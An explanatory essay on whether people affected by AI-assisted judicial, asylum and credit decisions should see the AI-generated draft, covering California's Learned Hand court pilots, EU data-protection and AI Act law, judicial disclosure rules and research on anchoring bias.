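# Showing the Machine's Draft to People Affected by AI-Assisted Decisions

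## What a machine's draft is and what showing it could mean

A machine's draft is material that an AI system prepares for the official who decides a case and that reaches the official before the decision is final. It may be a score, a recommendation, a summary or a full text. Courts, lenders and public agencies increasingly use such drafts. The affected person, meaning the person whose case it is or that person's lawyer, usually gets only the decision and some reasons for it. Whether the affected person should also see the draft has become a practical question in California. Early in 2026, the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties, two of the state's largest trial courts, began testing Learned Hand, an AI tool that writes research memos and draft rulings for judges.

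Shlomo Klapper, a former clerk at a federal appeals court, founded Learned Hand, the company behind the tool, in 2024. The software runs on a combination of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), an investigation based on court contracts and emails. When Learned Hand announced the Los Angeles partnership in March 2026, it said that a judge or research attorney uploads the filings in a case and gets back an organized record, legal research, analysis and a draft, with links to the source material in the case file. The drafts include orders and bench memos, the briefing notes that a judge reads before a hearing, according to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026). The tool can also work from samples of a judge's own writing. The company says that it tests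 for bias and accuracy, but as of late May 2026 it had published no results.

Los Angeles is running the larger test. About six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California trial judges often give the parties shortly before a hearing. The contract costs roughly $314,000. The test starts with civil motions, but CalMatters found that the contract includes a roadmap for testing in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The contract permits the tool's use on two kinds of criminal motion: motions to suppress evidence, and requests for relief filed by people who have already been convicted. Riverside has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven civil and probate attorneys access, mainly to draft research memos. The court's chief executive says that nobody there uses the tool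 to draft tentative rulings.

A litigant in either court might never learn that AI drafted a ruling. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document, and the state's standard for judges deciding cases, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), is only that they should consider disclosing AI use. Los Angeles also requires judges to review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, a summary of reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. Since AI did not write all of a ruling that a judge has edited, the court's disclosure requirement would apply to almost no rulings.

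It is also unclear whose cases the tool has been used on. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the testing. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that the court tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases, and that it is months or years away from implementing anything of the kind. The contract, however, allows testing on live cases, and the spokesperson's account is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. An instruction to edit drafts before they become tentative rulings makes sense only if some motions are still pending. In an interview for *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge in the pilot, described using AI to help draft rulings and orders. The practice may have changed between March and May, or different people may have meant different things by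 "testing", and a litigant has no way to tell which.

Judges outside California also work this way. Learned Hand's users include the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states. Wu also reports a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, in which more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about 22 percent used one daily or weekly.

### The path of a decision

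In an AI-assisted decision, a machine produces an output from data about a person, and a human reads that output, makes the final decision and states the reasons. In Britain's asylum system, for example, the Home Office (the interior ministry) interviews an applicant and keeps a transcript. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a summary, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A caseworker reads the summary, decides the claim and gives reasons. The applicant attends the interview and receives the outcome but does not see the steps in between. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses its AI tools in their cases.

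Judges do not always follow that order. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) is a Louisiana appeals judge's guide to using AI in a judge's own office. In its process, the judge first reviews the briefs and the record, does preliminary research and settles on a direction for the analysis, all without AI. The judge then has the machine write a memo that summarizes the arguments without taking a position. The machine writes a full draft only after the court has chosen its position, and the prompt for that draft includes the outcome and the reasons. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that he sometimes has AI write up a ruling after he has decided the case. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit, described a draft as something to build on with more facts and case law, which saves time over starting from nothing. All three judges Wu interviewed about drafting said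 that they do not let AI decide how they will rule.

The value of seeing the draft depends on whether the machine writes it before or after the judge forms a view. A draft written before may influence the outcome, so the affected person has an interest in answering it. A draft written afterwards is closer to dictation, and disclosing it would mostly reveal what the judge was already thinking.

A machine can also do a good deal of work that its output doesn't show. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had an AI agent, Claude Fable 5, examine a federal agency's decision to rescind its environmental review regulations and assess whether the agency had answered the objections. The public docket held 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the agent worked out a search strategy, read more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a structured memorandum with precise citations. Ho and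 Martin thought the memo was a strikingly useful starting point. But when they went through the agent's steps, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it could have missed an objection that only one group had raised. Someone who saw only the memo could not have known this. Seeing how the machine arrived at a draft can therefore matter more than seeing the draft itself.

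### Four kinds of draft

A score is the most compact kind of draft. The program COMPAS, for example, gives the court a risk score that estimates the chance that a person will commit another crime. CalMatters cites an analysis in which COMPAS more often labelled Black people as likely to reoffend than white people with similar records. Nobody could detect that pattern from a single score, even their own, because finding it requires comparing many people.

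A recommendation names an action. The example from Los Angeles is so far hypothetical. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias, and many of the petitions come from prison. At a luncheon in March 2026, according to a judge who was there, two senior judges said that Learned Hand could generate tentative decisions to deny such a petition or advance it to the next stage. Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, denied any plan to do this. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it and said that no such use had begun. Because the court appoints a lawyer only once a petition appears to have merit, some petitioners would have no lawyer to help them respond to the machine's recommendation, and they might not learn of it.

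A summary may influence a decision even if it contains no verdict. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers cannot use the summarization tool to decide a claim, and he called it an aid to casework. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, object that the tool generates new text with the language model GPT-4o and so can omit facts that bear on the claim. The pilot's results partly support their objection. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, according to an earlier ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of those who used the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in the information. The Home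 Office brought the tool into full use in April 2026.

A full text, such as a draft ruling from Learned Hand, can contain the other three. It summarizes the facts, recommends a result, perhaps cites a score, and justifies the result. The judge may keep parts of it in the final ruling, and the affected person then reads some of the machine's draft without knowing which sentences came from it.

### What to show, and when

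An agency that "shows the draft" might disclose only that it used AI, or it might release the input data, the output, the reasoning behind the output, or the model itself. It might do this before the decision, with it, or later if someone asks. The table lists what the affected person could do in each case.

| What the person sees | Before the decision | With the decision | Later, on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
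| The fact of AI use | Object to the tool, or ask for a human reading first | Decide whether to ask for more | Confirm a suspicion |
| The input data | Correct a wrong record before anyone relies on it | Argue on appeal that the record was wrong | Correct the record for future decisions |
| The output | Answer it while the decision-maker can still change course | Compare it with the final decision and the stated reasons | Look for errors that the stated reasons leave out |
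| The reasoning | Point out a missed source or a factor with too much weight | See which factors to dispute, or to change before applying again | Check whether the stated reasons match |
| The model itself | Have an expert test it, if time allows | Support an appeal with test results | Look for error or bias across many cases |

Some of the rows need qualification. With a language model, input data includes the prompt as well as facts about the person and, for a tool like Learned Hand, samples of the judge's earlier writing. Reasoning may be a list of factors and their weights for a simple score, but for a written draft it includes both the argument on the page and the record of what the machine searched for and retrieved. The argument on the page may not be a faithful explanation, one that reports the factors that produced the output. The model itself is of little use to most people without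 an expert to examine it.

The right-hand column has its own weakness, because people must know enough to ask. Under the Los Angeles and Riverside policies, a litigant whose judge edited an AI draft has no particular reason to suspect that the draft existed.

### The case for showing and the case for hiding

Arguments about disclosure use a few terms for its effects. *Anchoring* is the pull of an early figure or conclusion on a later judgment. KFI AM 640 reports that a Los Angeles judge outside the pilot worries that the AI's tentative decision becomes the judge's "reference point". *Contestability* means that the affected person has enough information, and a procedure, to argue that a decision is wrong and that the official should revoke it. *Recourse* is knowing what to change to get a better decision next time, as when an unsuccessful loan applicant learns that a lower credit card balance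 would have been enough. *Gaming* is changing what a system measures without changing what the measurement stands for, as when the applicant moves the card debt to an account that the lender cannot see instead of paying it down.

The case for showing the draft is that the people affected know the facts better than the official does. An asylum seeker remembers what happened, and a litigant has lived with the dispute for months or years, while the official may have a few hours for the file. The affected person is therefore best placed to notice when a summary leaves something out. Lawyers already catch mistakes in the documents they can see. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued documents with citations to cases that do not exist, false quotations and false descriptions of a complaint. They attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern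 who had used AI. Wu reports that attorneys alerted the judges, who then made corrections. According to Ho and Martin, one of the judges had also described motions to dismiss as denied when they had succeeded.

Those errors came to light because they had reached the published text. A draft can also mislead a judge about the facts without leaving any false citations in the ruling. Nobody outside the judge's chambers could trace that mistake without seeing the draft. If the affected person saw it before the decision, they could correct the mistake without an appeal. There is also a simpler argument from fairness, that people ought to have a chance to answer any case against them that the deciding official reads.

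The case for hiding the draft starts with the fact that a draft is not a decision. Rob Oftring, the Los Angeles court's chief spokesman, defended the pilot by pointing out that judges have long had research attorneys and law clerks who summarize, analyze and draft for them. Litigants do not ordinarily get to read a clerk's memo. Privacy lets a judge try out a view and drop it. In Schlegel's workflow, the judge asks the machine for the strongest argument in support of the ruling under review and then for the best counterargument, so the file will end up containing fluent text for a position the judge rejected. A losing party who obtained that text would build an appeal on it, and the higher court would spend its time on an argument nobody had adopted.

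Ho and Martin argue that enforceable contracts and court policy should protect judicial deliberations. They worry that AI companies might revise their own litigation strategy after reading a judge's prompt history, but an ordinary party who read it would gain much the same advantage. Judges who expected disclosure might ask the machine fewer frank questions, or stay close to its draft to avoid explaining why they departed from it. With scores, there is a further risk that people who learn which factors count will tell others, some of whom will change only those factors.

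## What the law already entitles people to see

European law comes closest to giving people a right to see a machine's draft, but in most cases it doesn't grant one. A person in the EU can usually obtain the facts used in a draft and any score the machine produced. If the machine in effect made the decision, the person can also demand an explanation. Often neither right covers a written draft that an official reads, edits and signs, and neither guarantees that the person can see it before the official decides. The United States has no general law of this kind. Lenders there must give reasons when they refuse credit, and a defendant's access to a risk score depends on constitutional rulings.

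### The 2017 dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organization can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, the person consents, or legislation authorizes them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

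Article 15 of the GDPR gives anyone the right to access the personal data an organization holds about them, whether a human or a machine made the decision. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding on its own. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017) took that as strong evidence that the law created no right to explanation. The European Parliament had proposed putting one in the body of the law, but the final text left it out. They also distinguished between how a system works in general and why it produced a particular result. Articles 13 and 14 require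 organizations to provide "meaningful information" around the time they collect someone's data, when there is usually no decision to explain, so the phrase can only refer to how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same phrase, and they argued that it should mean the same thing there.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. In their view, information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to contest a decision, and a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision. They also thought that explaining how a system works in general often explains particular results too, because someone who knows how a fixed model treats each input, and knows their own inputs, can work out why they got their result.

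Both sides were arguing about decisions made without real human involvement. Wachter and her colleagues warned that the word "solely" might let an organization escape the rule by giving a person a nominal role. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which count human review only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. Amsterdam's court of appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was much more than symbolic.

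Whether Article 22 and the duty to provide meaningful information apply to a machine's draft depends largely on how the official used it. Both may apply if a judge signs the draft without checking it, but neither applies if the judge checks every source and rewrites half the ruling. The two rulings can look identical from outside, so the affected person couldn't show that they had a right to learn about the draft without already knowing how the judge used it.

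The GDPR also has gaps where drafts matter most. A separate directive covers police and criminal justice, and member states can restrict people's access to their personal data to protect judicial independence.

### The Dutch minute

The closest thing to a machine's draft in the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is the "minute", an internal memo of the Dutch immigration service that the court considered in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). A case officer without authority to sign decisions would draft one and send it to a colleague for review, with a minute explaining the reasons. The minute set out the applicant's personal details, the history of the case, the applicant's statements and the relevant law. It ended with a legal analysis, which could run from a few sentences to several pages and might assess the applicant's credibility.

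Until July 2009 the service gave the minute to any applicant who asked. It stopped because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers had begun to record their exchanges of views less often. After that, applicants received only a summary of the personal data in the minute.

Three applicants, YS, M and S, went to court. The service had rejected YS's asylum claim. It had given M and S residence permits without stating its reasons. M's permit was based on the danger M would face after deportation, not on refugee status, and the minute was the only place M might have found the reasons for that.

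The CJEU held that facts about the applicant were personal data wherever they appeared in the document, even inside the legal analysis, so the applicant could have them. The analysis itself was not personal data, but at most information about how the authority had assessed the applicant's situation and applied the law to it. The Court reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check and correct their data, and an applicant cannot correct a legal analysis in that sense. A request for the analysis is a request for access to administrative documents, which data protection law doesn't provide. Even for the facts, the service could send a full and intelligible summary instead of a copy.

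The applicants had also relied on the right to see one's file in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This argument also failed because the relevant article binds only the EU's own institutions. The Court acknowledged that the article reflects a general principle of EU law, but it did not rule on that principle because the Dutch courts had not asked about it.

The same reasoning would apply if a language model had written the minute. The date the applicant fled would be personal data, but the passage applying refugee law would not. The ruling is more useful for a summary like the one Britain's Home Office generates from asylum interviews, because almost everything in it is about the applicant. An applicant who obtained all the personal data in a summary could compare it with the interview transcript and see what the machine had left out.

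The Court's distinction is hard to defend, though. Whether someone's story is believable seems to be as much a fact about that person as a step in applying the law. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. It is not obvious why an examiner's opinion of an answer relates to the candidate but an immigration officer's opinion of a statement doesn't relate to the applicant. The Court also became more generous about copies in a 2023 case involving the Austrian credit agency CRIF, when it held that people can have extracts from documents, or even whole documents, if they need them to exercise their rights. An applicant who asked for a minute today would have better arguments than YS did, but would still have to overcome a ruling directly on the point.

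### When a score counts as the decision

People can also gain access to a draft by arguing that it was in effect the decision. That argument succeeded in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

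The CJEU held that calculating how likely someone is to repay can itself be a "decision" under Article 22, because the word covers any act that seriously affects a person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency makes an automated decision by producing the score.

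The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

Article 22 can still apply to a machine's output when a human is involved at the end of the process. It prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. If the output counts as the decision, the organization therefore needs a legal basis for deciding that way, in addition to any duty to explain the decision.

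It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to other drafts. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the Court relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do. The Court set no threshold for what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Someone who wanted to use the ruling against a ministry would have to show how often its officials follow the machine's recommendations, and the ministry would hold the figures. Those figures would also be ambiguous, because a careful official who agreed with 95 percent of a good tool's recommendations would have the same record as a careless one who read only 5 percent of them, rejected those, and accepted the rest unread.

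A summary raises another difficulty because it may contain no recommendation to follow or reject. The worry about a gap is weaker when one institution both runs the tool and makes the decision, because that institution can't blame its ignorance on a separate company. A judge who uses a vendor's drafting tool is somewhere in between, because the judge decides but may know no more about how the model produced its text than a bank knows about how a SCHUFA score was calculated.

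### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU answered the question behind the 2017 dispute. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, so the explanation apparently concerned a different result from the one that led the phone company to refuse her.

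Getting a better explanation took years. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain itself, and in 2019 a federal court found that the firm had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that judgment, then decided that the firm had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert. The expert concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value that the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that all this was true.

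The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions, as Selbst and Powles had argued. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complicated. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

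The judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds "and how they have been used". That would require a good deal more disclosure, but the press release has no legal force.

The CJEU also addressed the mismatch between the two results by saying that if the firm had never given CK the profile that led the phone company to refuse her, she could obtain it through the ordinary right of access. For machine drafts, the right of access may matter more than the right to an explanation, because it applies even when a human made the final decision. A person should be able to use it to see a score that an official considered and rejected.

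Read together with the Dutch case, this means that data protection law lets people see a machine's conclusion about them if it is a number. If the machine writes three pages of legal reasoning to the same effect, they can see the facts in those pages but probably not the reasoning. This is odd because people get the weakest access to the drafts that give them the most to dispute.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the Court rejected that approach. A company that claims secrecy must now give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A vendor of drafting software therefore couldn't block access just by calling its system proprietary, but the affected person might still see very little because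 the authority or court can withhold some of the material.

The phrase "actually applied" would be hard to satisfy with a language model. An engineer can calculate what each input contributed to a scoring formula, but the argument in a machine-written ruling may have little to do with how the model reached the outcome, so disclosing that argument might not faithfully explain it. An honest organization could provide the prompt, the material the system retrieved, and perhaps tests of how the draft changes when someone alters the facts. It is unclear whether a court would accept that.

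### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, deals with human-reviewed decisions more directly. Article 86 covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and it does not require them to be based solely on that output. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision.

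Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list covers fields including migration, access to essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It includes tools that help judges research the law and apply it to the facts, so Article 86 can apply to a draft ruling.

The most useful word in this right to an explanation is "role". A proper answer would tell the person whether the machine summarized the file, recommended an outcome or wrote the ruling. It would also say whether this happened before or after the official had formed a view, because the timing changes the machine's role. But a court could explain the draft's role without showing the draft. It might truthfully reply that AI prepared a first version and the judge revised it, which would not tell the person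 what the first version contained. The right also arises only once there is a decision, so it can't help anyone correct a draft in time.

Some drafting tools may not count as high-risk at all. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III field from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task or improves work a human has already completed. A vendor could argue that a tool that writes up a judge's finished decision only improves the judge's work. It could also call a summarization tool preparatory, though that looks like a poor description of an asylum summary, where an omission can decide the case. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish final ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

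It is also hard to tell when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but did not amend Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the amendments leave alone keep their original dates. On paper, then, people have had this right since August, although the provisions around it start later.

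| Provision | What it does | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 86 | Lets people ask for an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 6 | Determines which Annex III systems are high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Makes developers give their customers the information needed to interpret a system's output | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Makes organizations tell people that they used a high-risk system in a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |
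| Article 111(2) | Brings in public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 86 seems to have no effect until Article 6 applies, because a system is high-risk only by virtue of Article 6. One could argue that Article 86 works already, since anyone can look up what Annex III contains, but even then few people would know to ask before organizations have to tell them about the system. The organizations might also be unable to answer. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev for companies that use AI, describes how the organization that made the decision must explain it but depends on the developer for the necessary information.

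The last row of the table may matter most for courts and ministries. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A court that installed a drafting tool in 2026 and didn't significantly change it might owe no one an explanation until then, and a lender's old scoring system might stay outside the Act indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly.

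### What judges have to disclose

In many places, judges don't have to disclose even that AI played a part in a decision. California's Rule 10.430 requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a written policy on accuracy, confidentiality and disclosure, as Hoodline's *LA Superior Court Pilots Learned Hand AI For Judges* (2026) reports. But the policy has to cover only court staff and the work judges do outside deciding cases. Standard 10.80 covers deciding cases, and California's standards are only recommendations. So unless the local court has adopted a stricter rule, a judge who issues a ruling written entirely by AI need only consider disclosing it, even though a court employee who publishes a notice written entirely by AI must do so.

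Guidance for judges in England and Wales is even less strict about disclosure. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, but they have no general obligation to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance treats the use of AI as part of that work.

Colombia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, held in ruling T-323 of 2024 that judges who use AI must disclose it, including what they used it for and where its output appears. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT questions in a case about whether an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment in full, and had included the answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot after reaching a decision. Of these rules, only Colombia's would help someone find out which parts of a ruling came from a machine.

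In the United States, most of the political attention has gone to fake citations. After two federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had drafted with AI, Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called in October 2025 for formal rules across the federal courts. In New York, Senator Michelle Hinchey has introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on invented legal authority. Despite its headline, Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that using AI would not in itself be misconduct, and neither would good-faith interpretation or a trivial error that the judge could quickly correct. The bill would deter mistakes that a lawyer can already catch by looking up a citation, but it wouldn't reveal a draft that had led a judge to misunderstand the facts.

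### Whether people ought to have a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral claim to more than the partial access the law may give them. Her argument rests on their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their own interests within institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. To do this, people need to know the rules so they can plan for future decisions, and how an institution applied those rules to them so they can hold it to account for past ones. Opaque systems prevent both, so Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people an account of which rules they applied, how those rules led to the result, and what justifies them.

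Others think that this asks more of machines than anyone asks of humans. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) made the point early, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and people accept everyday reasons when an official explains a decision, so they saw no good ground for demanding something deeper from an algorithm. Huang and Grote (2026) trace how the objection has developed in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to explanation would require far more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice now provide, so its defenders must either revise it heavily or give it up. Taylor adds that the explanations available for algorithms may ignore context or miss what actually made the difference.

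A less demanding option is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. For instance, the bank would have approved the loan if the person's income had been $5,000 higher. Huang and Grote note that these explanations are easy to produce and don't require anyone to examine the model's inner workings. Under certain conditions they identify what made the difference, and most people can follow them, since children learn to reason this way between about five and twelve. The EU court also suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough for CK. But Huang and Grote think that counterfactuals are bad at exposing errors in the data or the computation, so they don't meet the needs of everyone who wants to contest a decision. Some philosophers who accept the right to explanation also doubt that informed self-advocacy can justify it without appeal to other values.

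This debate is mostly about scores. The double-standard objection is in one respect stronger for written drafts, because litigants don't see the memos that human clerks write, and the Dutch applicants lost their case over a memo by a human officer. Anyone who thinks a litigant should see the machine's draft has to explain why the clerk's memo can stay private.

The objection about excessive demands is weaker here, however, because handing over an existing document doesn't require a method for explaining a neural network. Equal treatment also doesn't always mean secrecy. A defendant in a US federal court ordinarily sees the probation officer's presentence report before sentencing. If a machine wrote that report, equal treatment would mean showing it. What equal treatment requires depends on the document's function, because disclosure of human-written documents already varies greatly from one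 kind to another.

A clerk usually works for one judge, while the same model may draft for hundreds, so a flaw in it would recur across all their cases. That could justify a stricter standard for machines, but it isn't clear that showing each person their own draft is the right response. Huang and Grote distinguish between contesting a single decision, which falls to the person it affects, and establishing that a system is reliable, which requires statistical expertise that most people lack. An audit is therefore a better response to a recurring flaw than thousands of individual disclosures.

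If an official's stated reasons are complete and true, the person already has what they need to argue back, so informed self-advocacy doesn't obviously require the draft as well. The claim to see the draft is much stronger in cases like M's, where the decision came with no reasons, or CK's, where the explanation didn't fit the result.

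## How a draft sways the person who decides

An official can give honest reasons for a decision and still leave out something that shaped it, because people often don't notice when a number they heard early on has influenced them. In one German experiment, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor and asked for either 12 or 34 months in prison. Fifteen of the 16 trial judges said the student's demand was irrelevant to their sentence, according to *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a survey of the research on the legal blog The Law Project. Yet judges who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer for the same crime, according to *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack. If a machine's draft works the same way, the affected person can't detect its influence from the judge's reasons, and the judge may not know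 about it either.

### Measuring the pull of a number

Psychologists measure anchoring by showing one group a high number and another group a low one, then asking both for the same judgment. The anchoring index compares how far the judgments moved with how far apart the numbers were:

anchoring index = (average judgment of the high group − average judgment of the low group) ÷ (high number − low number)

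The index is 0 if the number made no difference and 1 if judgments moved exactly as far as the number did.

The best-known legal example is *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). Junior lawyers read about a woman caught shoplifting, then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Each participant wrote that number on the questionnaire as the months demanded, then chose a sentence. By The Law Project's rounded figures for the 52 participants, those who threw a 3 gave 5 months on average and those who threw a 9 gave 8. The sentences differ by 3 months and the anchors by 6, so the index is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Because the averages are rounded to whole months, the true index could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67.

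The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's popular account of the study, which Quotosaurus reproduces, also puts the effect at 50 percent but describes the participants as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich 2006), a review of this research by one of the experimenters, describes them as junior lawyers. Experience doesn't seem to offer much protection, though. Across several experiments, Englich found that senior judges were as susceptible as beginners and differed mainly in being more confident. The table gives the index for four experiments, calculated from The Law Project's figures.

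| Source of the number | Participants | Anchors, in months | Average sentences, in months | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 | 5 and 8 | 0.50 |
| A demand labelled as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 | 4 and 6 | 0.33 |
| A computer science student | 16 trial judges | 12 and 34 | 28 and 35.75 | 0.35 |
| A journalist's question | 42 judges and prosecutors | 12 and 36 | 25 and 33 | 0.33 |

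An index of a third is large for numbers that should have no effect. If the same index applied to a machine's recommended sentence, a recommendation a year too long would add about four months in prison.

These are small experiments on invented cases, and the literature as a whole probably overstates the effect somewhat. A meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, summarized by Palo Alto University, found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in experiments that included a group with no anchor, and 0.91 in those that only compared one anchor with another. It also found signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. A machine's recommendation, unlike a dice throw, is supposed to be relevant. The meta-analysis presents only preliminary evidence that relevant numbers have larger effects, although *The debiasing paradox*, a paper on Chinese and American courts, cites it as confirming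 this.

### Why a rejected number still matters

Englich attributes anchoring to the facts that a suggested sentence brings to mind. A judge considering whether five years is the right sentence looks for facts that would support it, such as the defendant's use of force. Those facts are then easier to recall when the judge chooses a sentence, so it ends up closer to five years even if the judge has rejected that figure. To test this, she and her colleagues had legal experts roll dice and then sort words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had rolled a high number sorted the incriminating words faster than those who had rolled a low one.

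Another explanation is that an anchor leaves people's sense of a thing unchanged and distorts only how they translate that sense into a number. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes an experiment by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon in which people guessed a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just thought about the weight of a raccoon. But when asked how many grand pianos would balance a giraffe, they gave the usual answers.

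If anchors work by bringing facts to mind, a machine's written draft should influence a judge at least as much as a number does, because it supplies one side's facts directly. If anchors distort only how people use a scale, a draft that recommends denying a motion and contains no figures might not anchor the judge, although it could still persuade them. Both mechanisms may well operate, and Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that any single explanation accounts for all the results.

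Their experiments with American judges show that rejecting a number does not stop it from influencing a decision. Federal magistrate judges read a case about a badly injured plaintiff and set a damage award. Half first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case, which claimed it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for federal court. Nearly all of them denied the motion, as they should have, but this half then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who never saw the motion. A machine's draft might likewise influence a judge who rejects it as plainly wrong.

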